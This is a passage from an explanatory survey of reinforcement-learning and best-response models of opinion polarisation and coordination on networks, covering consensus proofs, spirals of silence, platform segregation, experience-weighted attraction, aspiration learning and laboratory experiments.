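Meylahn and Meylahn (2024), in *How social reinforcement learning can lead to metastable polarisation*, proved that at any learning rate and exploration rate strictly between 0 and 1, a finite connected network reaches consensus with probability one and then stays there. Coexistence can still look permanent in simulations, because the errors become so rare at low learning rates. A version of the proof follows directly from the model's rules, starting with the permanence of consensus.

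Suppose every player favours opinion 1. A player who voices 1 hears agreement, so the value they assign to 1 rises or stays at 1. A player who explores by voicing −1 hears disagreement, so the value they assign to −1 falls or stays at −1. The gap between the two values never shrinks, so nobody changes opinion again.

Consensus is possible from any other state. Because the network is connected, whenever players disagree, some link joins a player i who favours one opinion to a player j who favours the other. By chance, i may speak to j many times in a row. Each time i voices their own opinion, its value moves towards −1, and each time i voices j's opinion, its value moves towards 1. Let h be the smallest whole number for which (1 − α)^h is less than one half. However strong i's convictions were, after i has voiced each opinion h times, the value of i's original opinion is negative and the value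 of j's opinion is positive, so i now favours j's opinion. At a learning rate α of 0.05, h is 14, so 28 statements are enough. j's values do not change during these exchanges, because j only replies.

More players can then adopt the same opinion, one at a time, across the remaining links. With n players this takes at most n − 1 conversions, and so at most 2h(n − 1) steps. Each of these steps has a positive probability, since any player may be chosen to speak to any neighbour and may voice either opinion. So there is some s > 0 such that, from any starting state, the players reach consensus within 2h(n − 1) steps with probability at least s. The probability that they fail to do so in k successive periods of this length is at most (1 − s)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

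The argument does not use cohesion and holds for every connected network. It is also of very little use for estimating the waiting time. For the two triangles, it relies on a coincidence such as D, E and F each making 28 suitable statements to the right neighbour one after another, which is far less likely than the routes players will actually take.

### Long-lived is not the same as permanent

To see how long coexistence lasts, Meylahn and Meylahn simulated 100 players on spatial networks for up to ten billion steps. They used a learning rate of 0.25 to give the runs a better chance of finishing. Players reached consensus sooner when the linking distance was larger. At the smaller distances, the time to consensus varied enormously, and a few runs took far longer than the rest.

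In one run, a group of just under 20 players had formed by step 10,000 and kept its own opinion until about step 5.8 million, then quickly gave it up. Such states are metastable, like those under the log-linear rule. Banisch and Olbrich stopped their simulations of 100 players after 2 million steps, so they would have classed this run as lasting polarisation. Meylahn and Meylahn therefore reinterpret the earlier probabilities of consensus as probabilities of consensus within 20,000 steps per player.

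Both results are correct because they take two limits in a different order. With a fixed learning rate α, the players reach consensus as time goes to infinity. If the run instead lasts a fixed multiple of 1/α, then as α goes to 0 the estimates become more exact, and the probability that the two triangles still differ at the end approaches 1. Under the normal approximation, the chance that a bridge player favours the wrong opinion shrinks roughly like e^(−1/(4α)). So 1/α has much the same role here as the payoff sensitivity β under the log-linear rule, and waiting times should grow exponentially with 1/α.

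Meylahn and Meylahn also connect the learners to the voter model, an older model from physics and probability theory in which a randomly chosen player copies a random neighbour. If the speaker keeps talking to the same neighbour until the two agree, and only then is the next speaker chosen at random, the players' opinions change exactly as in the voter model. Since polarisation can be metastable in the voter model on some networks, they argue that it can be metastable among learners too.

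This comparison shows that the same sequences of opinions are possible in both models, but not that they are similarly likely, so it is not much use for estimating waiting times. Cohesion matters because learners average over their neighbours, and a learner who stays with one neighbour until they agree never does this. In the two-triangle network, one voter at the bridge would copy the other after only nine steps on average. Learners who speak to a new neighbour each time, with a small learning rate, take far longer.

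### When both players explore and learn

Consensus is permanent only because replies are always honest. Meylahn and Meylahn changed this by letting both players on a randomly chosen link voice an opinion, explore and learn. Two players who explore at the same moment reward each other for voicing the opinion that nobody favours. After enough such coincidences, a player changes sides, and others may follow. In the long run, the players visit every configuration again and again. In a simulation with a learning rate of 0.25 and an exploration rate of 0.2, 50 players agreed on one opinion for a while, then moved to consensus on the other shortly after step one million.

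The condition on cohesion stays the same if every neighbour voices the wrong opinion with probability ε. The average reply shrinks from m to (1 − 2ε)m, which has the same sign as long as ε is below one half, so a learner with exact estimates would still favour the majority's opinion. But the margin for error is smaller. A bridge player's gap falls from 0.67 to 0.53 at an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, and even players in a consensus no longer have error-free estimates.

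Meylahn and Meylahn note that consensus also stops being permanent if new players with random convictions keep arriving. Whether opinions in a real population must eventually converge thus depends on details that have little visible effect in a short simulation.

### Learning whether to speak

In several later models, players have fixed opinions and learn whether to voice them. Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch built one in *The dynamics of opinion expression* (2019) to explain the spiral of silence, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people who believe they are in the minority fall silent and so make their side look even smaller. A player who speaks gains from neighbours who voice the same opinion, loses from those who voice the other, and incurs a cost c. Silent neighbours do not affect the player's payoff.

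Suppose a share f of a player's contacts belong to the player's own group, and speaking has a cost c. If everyone speaks, the payoff from speaking is f − (1 − f) − c, which is positive when f is above (1 + c)/2. If the other group is silent, the payoff is f − c, which is positive when f is above c. With a cost of 0.2, both groups can speak if each has more than 60 per cent of its contacts inside the group, but a group with only 30 per cent can speak if the other is silent. A well-connected minority can therefore dominate public debate while the majority stays silent.

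Gaisbauer and colleagues assume that all members of a group have the same share of contacts inside it, so in a pure equilibrium either the whole group speaks or none of it does. On an actual network, members with the smallest share may fall silent while the rest keep speaking. In the two triangles with a cost of 0.4, speaking requires a share of 0.7 when everyone else speaks, and C and D have only two thirds. If D falls silent first, C no longer hears any opposition and keeps speaking, as do the other four. The first triangle then no longer hears the second's opinion, because only D could voice it to them.

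In *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers*, Banisch, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2022) develop the theory for social media and find that even a strong majority can fall silent if a minority acts as a cohesive whole.

In these models the network is given, but Castillo and Cozzo (2025), in *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics*, let it form before players learn whether to speak. Players replace old links with new ones, prefer people who share their opinion, and meet new people either at random or through a friend. Meeting friends of friends can help a minority of 20 per cent, because it surrounds its members with supporters. But it also makes the majority more densely connected, and if nearly all new links form this way, the minority may end up on the edge of a network centred on the majority and fall silent.

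Their learners' behaviour also depends on the past. A group that has fallen silent may stay silent even after its network becomes cohesive enough for it to speak, because its members seldom try. Some randomness in their choices helps them find out that speaking would now be worthwhile, but too much makes it hard for both groups to keep speaking at the same time. The exploration rate matters similarly for D's unlucky estimate, which lasts because D seldom tests it.

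In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) give up to 1,000 players neural networks with a memory and let them learn through trial and error. Players guess which of two statements is true or stay silent, and earn rewards for being right and for conforming. The conformity reward is an average over neighbours, counting 0.1 for each who voices the same guess and −0.2 for each who does not, while silence earns 0. A player who cares only about conformity should therefore stay silent unless more than two thirds of the neighbours voice the same guess. A group needs a cohesion of at least 2/3 to keep all its members talking, and the two triangles only just meet this threshold.

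Players who put 80 per cent of the weight on conformity best matched the pattern of influence in part of the social network Bluesky. With these weights, a player who knows that all the neighbours are wrong earns 0.04 by agreeing with them, 0 by staying silent and −0.14 by telling the truth. In the simulations, such players often said the opposite of what they believed, and did so more often in clustered networks with two opposed camps. An observer who saw only what people said would overestimate how firmly the members of a cohesive group believe it.

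### Learning where to speak

Players can also use feedback to choose whom they interact with. In *A dynamical model of platform choice and online segregation* (Banisch, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), 500 users with fixed opinions learn which of five platforms to use. They value both approval and diversity, with a weight μ between 0 and 1 on diversity. On a platform where everybody agrees, a user earns 1 − μ. On a platform split equally between the two sides, approval and disapproval cancel out and the user earns μ. So when μ is above one half, all users would be better off on an evenly mixed platform.

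Segregation nevertheless remains stable up to a μ of about 0.79, and between 0.5 and 0.64 it is the only stable outcome. A user who moves alone to the opponents' platform meets only disapproval and no diversity, and earns −(1 − μ). Users gain only if many of them move together, just as the second triangle could profit from action 1 only if all three members switched. One very large mixed platform is also a stable outcome for μ between 0.64 and 0.875. Where both outcomes are stable, which one the users reach can depend on their history.

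### Polarisation without a network

People may also learn at different rates from good and bad news. In *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, Lefebvre, Deroy and Bahrami (2024) extended the social-feedback model with two learning rates, a higher one for information that confirms the learner's latest choice and a lower one for information that contradicts it. They simulated 10,000 people who never meet. Each repeatedly states a preference between two options and then receives a random positive or negative report on both. The options are equally good, so an unbiased learner's values for both would fluctuate around 0.

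With a confirming rate of 0.35 and a contradicting rate of 0.05, the population split into two camps with strong opposite preferences. This follows from the update rule, because good and bad reports about the option a person keeps choosing balance when 0.35·(1 − Q) equals 0.05·(1 + Q), which gives a value of 0.75. The other option settles at −0.75 in the same way. A learner with equal rates would need agreement from seven neighbours in eight to reach these values. Two opposed camps in survey data are therefore not enough to show that cohesive groups keep them apart. Lefebvre and colleagues found that echo chambers made the split faster and more extreme, but that it also appeared without them.

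## Other learning rules and the behaviour of people in experiments

The learners in the last section found out about an action only by using it. In other theories of learning, players may know what the other action would have earned, forget old payoffs, or stop looking for something better once their payoffs are good enough. These assumptions affect how cohesive a group must be to keep its action, and experiments give some idea of which theories describe people well.

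### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho proposed experience-weighted attraction in 1999 as a single rule that contains several older theories of learning as special cases. Guo applies a simplified version to coordination games on networks. Each player has an attraction to each action, which is a running score built up from payoffs. If the attractions are a1 and a0, the player uses action 1 with frequency

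p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(a1 − a0))).

This is the log-linear rule with attractions in place of current payoffs. The parameter λ, the accuracy of choice, corresponds to β in that rule.

Let U1 and U0 be the total payoffs that the two actions would earn against the neighbours' current behaviour. The attractions change at the rates

da1/dt = −ψ·a1 + (p + η(1 − p))·U1

da0/dt = −ψ·a0 + (1 − p + ηp)·U0.

The forgetting rate ψ determines how fast old payoffs lose weight. The third parameter, η, is the weight, between 0 and 1, on payoffs the player did not receive. With η = 1, both actions get full credit for what they would have earned. With η = 0, an action gets credit only in proportion to how often the player uses it.

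Guo treats p as a share of the player's time, so the model contains no chance events. Play settles down from almost every starting point, and it can't cycle forever. But if players choose at random instead, a pattern that lasts forever in this model may only last a long time, because they can have the runs of bad luck that eventually ended coexistence in the last section.

### Short memories and inaccurate choices

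If players are inaccurate enough or forget quickly enough, everyone ends up favouring the risk-dominant action on any network, even if all of them strongly preferred the other action at first. Attractions then stay small, so everyone uses both actions often. The risk-dominant action by definition earns more against neighbours who use each action about half the time, so everyone drifts towards it.

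One of Guo's examples uses the two-triangle network. Matching on action 1 gives each player 2, and matching on action 0 gives each player 3. In a mismatch, the user of action 1 gets 0 and the user of action 0 loses 5, so q is 0.3. With λ = 2, η = 1 and a high forgetting rate of 15, the bridge players end up using action 1 90 per cent of the time and the other four players 82 per cent. Very frequent mistakes select the risk-dominant action here, whereas the theory of stochastic stability relies on extremely rare ones.

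A long enough period of inaccuracy at the start has the same effect, even if players later become perfectly accurate. By then they all favour the risk-dominant action, and greater accuracy makes them choose it more consistently.

In Guo's model, greater accuracy helps coexistence persist. Wang and colleagues prove that under the log-linear rule, greater accuracy always raises the long-run probability of consensus. The results are compatible because in Guo's model, once play reaches a lasting pattern, chance never moves it out.

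### Judging an action only by what it earned

When players are accurate or have long memories, more than one pattern can last. Consider a player who uses action 1 nearly all the time. Setting the rates of change to zero gives a1 = U1/ψ and a0 = ηU0/ψ, so the player keeps action 1 if

U1 > ηU0.

With η = 1 this is the usual condition for a best response, apart from ties. With η = 0 the player only needs a positive payoff, because the attraction to an unused action fades to zero. Under the learning rule of the last section, by contrast, occasional exploration was enough for the estimates of both actions to approach their true payoffs.

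Guo shows that cohesion still determines which patterns can last at η = 0, but the thresholds differ. Each player using action 1 must have more than a share −u10/(u11 − u10) of their neighbours also using it, and each player using action 0 must have more than a share −u01/(u00 − u01) of their neighbours using action 0. With the first payoffs of the running example (3 and 2 for matches, 0 for a mismatch), both thresholds are zero, so C and D can use action 1 while the other four players use action 0. C earns 3 from matching D and could earn 4 by matching A and B, but gives the forgone payoff no weight.

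Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff means that a match on action 1 gives 1.5, a match on action 0 gives 0.5, and a mismatch gives −1.5. This changes no best response, and q is still 0.4. If the first triangle uses action 1 and the second uses action 0, D gets 0.5 from each of E and F and −1.5 from C, a total of −0.5. Switching would give D −1.5, so action 0 is its best response. With η = 0, however, D becomes dissatisfied with action 0 because it notices only its loss.

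Guo's condition, applied to all 64 configurations of the two triangles, gives the following numbers of lasting patterns in which everyone keeps almost entirely to one action:

| Weight on payoffs not received (η) | Payoffs 3, 2 and 0 | The same payoffs minus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

The four patterns in the last row are the stable configurations. Whether the number rises or falls depends on the product of the two match payoffs and the product of the two mismatch payoffs. If the match product is larger, every strict equilibrium can last, and players who ignore forgone payoffs may have other lasting patterns as well. If the mismatch product is larger, which requires both mismatch payoffs to be well below zero, every lasting pattern of this kind is an equilibrium, but some equilibria may not last. In the table, the match product is 6 and the mismatch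 product is 0 before the subtraction, and they are 0.75 and 2.25 after it.

Some coexistence can survive even in the second case. With η = 0 and long memories, Guo's equations also allow D to use action 0 three quarters of the time and action 1 the rest, while the other five players keep to their own triangle's action. D is disappointed by whichever action it uses, so it keeps switching to the other. The table leaves out such mixed patterns, so counting only the pure ones overstates how easily negative payoffs destroy a split.

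### Players who differ in memory and accuracy

Lasting patterns can outnumber stable configurations even when players give full weight to forgone payoffs. In Guo's two-triangle example, q is 0.3, just below the range from 1/3 to 2/3 in which coexistence is stable. If the first triangle uses action 1 and the second uses action 0, a third of D's neighbours use action 1, so D should switch. But if C, D's neighbour in the first triangle, forgets 30 times faster than everyone else, it uses action 1 only 82 per cent of the time. On average, 27 per cent of D's neighbours then use action 1, which is below q, so D keeps action 0 and the split lasts.

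Such differences can also make a cohesive group abandon its action. Suppose the members of a group favour the risk-dominant action but choose almost at random, while their opponents are accurate. A neighbour who favours the action uses it only about half the time, and so counts for about half as much. Guo proves that if no part of the group has cohesion of at least 2q, some combination of memories and accuracies leads everyone to the efficient action. With best responses, cohesion of q would have been enough for the group to keep the risk-dominant action. If q = 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so a triangle with cohesion 2/3 no longer meets it.

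Accurate players with long memories have the most influence when everyone starts out nearly indifferent. In a star of three players, Guo gives one outer player twice the accuracy and half the forgetting rate of the others. That player's initial preference has a weight of 0.53 in the outcome, compared with 0.32 for the centre and 0.15 for the other outer player. Guo also ran 100,000 calculations on random networks of 100 players with about ten neighbours each, and in nearly 99 per cent of them everyone ended up favouring the same action, much as other kinds of learners did on such networks.

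### Aspiration learning

Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff can also represent a player who hopes for a payoff of 1.5 per neighbour and counts anything less as a failure. Guo mentions this reading in an appendix, with aspirations that never change. In *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011), a player's aspiration is instead an average of past payoffs, weighted towards recent ones. The player repeats an action as long as its payoff is at least that high. If the payoff is lower, the player may try another action, and is more likely to do so when the shortfall is larger. Small random shocks occasionally shift the aspirations.

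The rule favours the efficient action. In their stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, and two who both hunt hare earn 3 each. If only one hunts stag, that player earns nothing and the other earns 2. Suppose both hunt hare and expect 3. A shock raises one player's aspiration, so that player tries stag. Both then earn less than they expect, and they experiment until they happen to hunt stag together, which satisfies them.

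A shock can disrupt stag hunting too. But if aspirations adjust slowly, the players still expect a payoff close to 4 when they next both hunt hare, so a payoff of 3 disappoints them. They will probably return to stag before their aspirations have fallen far enough to make hare acceptable. Chasparis and colleagues prove that, for the class of coordination games they define, making shocks rare and aspirations slow to adjust can bring the share of time spent on efficient outcomes arbitrarily close to 1.

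The class of games that Chasparis and colleagues study does not include every network game in this theory. One of its conditions is that, from any configuration that is neither stable nor efficient, some player can gain by switching without making anyone else worse off. The two triangles with the first payoffs fail this condition when A and B use action 1 and the other four use action 0, because only C gains by switching, and the switch lowers D's payoff from 6 to 4. However, they cite a simpler aspiration rule that leads to the highest total payoff in almost all games. In the stag hunt, that means everyone hunts stag, whereas under the log-linear rule everyone hunts hare.

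Cohesion can protect coexistence for a while under such rules, because members of a group get used to what they earn. In the long run, coexistence also depends on what they could earn by switching together.

### A ring with opposing preferences

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, tested how well best responses predict the behaviour of real groups. They placed 20 people on a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. Everyone chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds and earned 1 for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Half the participants also received a bonus for choosing red and the other half for choosing blue, and the two kinds alternated round the ring.

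If all participants choose their bonus colour, each matches two of four neighbours, so the users of either colour have cohesion 1/2. With a bonus of 1, a participant keeps the bonus colour if at least 3/8 of their neighbours use it, which requires two of the four. With a bonus of 3, the threshold falls to 1/8, which requires only one. By the version of the theorem with individual thresholds, coexistence is stable in both cases, but only with the larger bonus would a participant keep the colour after losing one matching neighbour.

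With the smaller bonus, all three groups soon agreed on one colour and kept it to the end. With the larger bonus, both colours remained in use for all 150 rounds in all three groups. The simulations in which players sometimes made random errors had predicted both outcomes. If players had always chosen their best response, both colours would have remained in use under either bonus.

The estimated error rates explain the difference. Across this and a second experiment, 96 per cent of choices were best responses, and the log-linear rule fitted the errors with β = 1.5. Under coexistence with a bonus of 1, an error lowers a player's payoff by 1, so the rule gives it a probability of 18 per cent. The group then makes three or four errors per round, and two well-placed ones are enough to start a cascade. With a bonus of 3, an error lowers the payoff by 3 and has a probability of about 1 per cent.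 The group then makes one error every four or five rounds, and a single error gives no neighbour a reason to follow.

The results support the premise that people usually choose best responses. They also confirm that a configuration can satisfy the cohesion theorem and still collapse within minutes if its members have no more neighbours making the same choice than the theorem requires.

The second experiment, with seven further groups of 20, challenged a different assumption. Mäs and Helbing linked each participant only to people with the opposite bonus. If everyone starts on their bonus colour, nobody matches a neighbour, so all should switch, find that they still match nobody, and switch back. With the smaller bonus, simulated players kept switching for 150 rounds, even when they made random errors. In all three groups of people with that bonus, participants stopped almost at once and agreed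 on one colour. They evidently noticed that their neighbours were about to switch. With the larger bonus, the cycle was also brief, although agreement later broke down in one of the four groups.

The equilibrium theorem still holds despite this result, because players in a stable configuration are right to expect their neighbours to repeat their actions. The result does weaken predictions about how play reaches such a configuration, and especially the prediction that play can cycle when everyone switches at once.

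### Four groups of five

*Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment closest to a direct test of cohesive groups. Each of the four sessions had 20 participants, who played on two kinds of network. In one, they formed four groups of five. Each participant's neighbours were the other four members of their group and one person from another group, so every group had cohesion 0.8. In the other, each participant had five randomly chosen neighbours. Each session included two rounds of 30 periods on each kind of network.

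The game was a stag hunt. Two people choosing the efficient action earned 5 each, and two choosing the safe one earned 3 each. In a mismatch, the efficient action earned 1 and the safe one 4. The threshold for the efficient action is therefore 2/3, or four neighbours out of five. A group of five can keep playing the efficient action while everyone else plays safe, but only if each member has all four others as neighbours and they all play it too. The safe action is easier for a group to keep, since each member needs only two neighbours who also play it.

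About 85 per cent of participants chose the efficient action at first. In simulations of best responses from that starting point, most of the networks with groups ended with both actions in use, and most of the random networks ended with everyone choosing the safe action. Most participants, however, stayed with the efficient action on both kinds of network, and the share who used it did not differ significantly between the two.

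The two actions coexisted in two of the eight networks with groups, where coexistence means that at least four members of one group used the efficient action throughout the last five periods while at least four members of another played safe. Antonioni and colleagues report that coexistence was more common on these networks than on the random ones. This agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence because so few groups began by playing safe that there was rarely a mix of actions for the network to preserve.

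Participants' choices also lacked the sharp threshold that best responses require. On the networks with groups, below the threshold, each additional neighbour choosing the efficient action raised the probability that a participant chose it by about 16 percentage points. Crossing the threshold added only another 9 points. Having chosen the efficient action in the previous period had a larger effect, raising the probability of choosing it again by 50 points. When Antonioni and colleagues used the rule participants actually followed in their simulations, the predicted difference between the two networks disappeared, as it had in the laboratory.

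This inertia is a reason for caution about high rates of best responses in other experiments. Once a group has agreed on an action, someone who repeats it out of habit is also choosing a best response. The 96 per cent rate that Mäs and Helbing found includes many such easy decisions, so it is weaker evidence of how people behave at a boundary between two groups.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Antonioni and colleagues also had mixed results. Keser and co-authors found that people on a ring tended to settle on the safe action, while groups in which everyone interacted with everyone else chose the efficient one more often. In rings of eight people, My and co-authors often saw the efficient action win, and a kind of imitation described play better than best responses did. Cassar studied 18 people with an average of four neighbours each, on rings, random networks and small-world networks, which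 combine local clusters with a few long links. Most of the ten runs of about 80 rounds ended with everyone choosing the efficient action. Both best responses and inertia helped explain individual choices.

### How errors vary with their cost

In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) linked all 20 participants in a group to one another and let them play for 200 rounds. In one version, 11 people preferred one action and nine preferred the other. A complete network cannot support both actions when everyone has the same threshold, but it can here because the two camps have different thresholds. If everyone chooses their preferred action, members of the larger camp match 10 of their 19 neighbours (53 per cent) and need to match 43 per cent, while members of the smaller camp match 8 of 19 (42 per cent) and need to match 33 per cent.

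More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round, and errors became less frequent over time. The frequency of errors depended on what the best response would earn but not on what the error itself would earn, contrary to the log-linear rule, in which only the difference between the two payoffs matters. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated on purpose to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome.

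Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, reached a different conclusion using the choices in the two ring experiments. They found that errors were rarer when they lowered the payoff more, as the log-linear rule requires. Lim and Neary point out that half of the treatments in those data had only six possible payoffs, compared with 80 in each of their own. More fundamentally, the ring data can hardly separate the two explanations. With four neighbours, the payoffs of a participant's two colours always add up to 4 plus the bonus, so for a given bonus, a higher payoff from the best response always means a larger loss from an error.

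The distinction affects how long cohesive groups last. If errors depend only on what the best response earns, players deep inside a group should still err less often than players at the boundary, who match fewer neighbours. But the very long waiting times calculated for large groups depend on the exact form of the log-linear rule, so they are much less certain than the claim that players rarely make errors that lose them a large payoff.

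Mäs and Nax also found that some people deviated more often than others, and that deviations varied with the payoffs people had received, in ways that resemble trial and error. Mäs and Helbing describe participants who kept choosing their bonus colour at a loss, apparently to win over their neighbours. Such people don't fit the assumption that players consider only the immediate payoff from switching on their own, and a few of them at a boundary could be enough to end coexistence.

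### What participants could see

The three main experiments all gave participants enough information to work out a best response:

| Experiment | Links | Shown after each round | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäs and Helbing | Ring, four neighbours each | Neighbours' last choices | Neighbours' payoffs and bonuses, the network |
| Antonioni and colleagues | Groups of five or random, five neighbours each | Number of neighbours on each action, own payoff | Neighbours' payoffs and individual choices, the network |
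| Lim and Neary | Everyone linked to everyone | Summary of the last round | Summaries of earlier rounds |

The first two experiments hid neighbours' payoffs so that participants could not copy whoever earned most, so they are good tests of best responses but leave imitation largely untested. None of the three experiments tests whether people can learn a best response from their own payoffs alone, because participants could always calculate what the other action would have earned and so, in Guo's terms, were free to set η to 1.

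An experiment on learning from feedback would have to hide both the payoff table and the neighbours' choices, and show people only what they had just earned. The experimenter could then distinguish between the theories by raising or lowering every payoff by the same amount. This should not affect people who learn the true value of both actions. People who respond only to whether a payoff feels good or bad should keep both actions in use more often when all payoffs are high, and abandon even cohesive arrangements more often when a mismatch brings a large loss.
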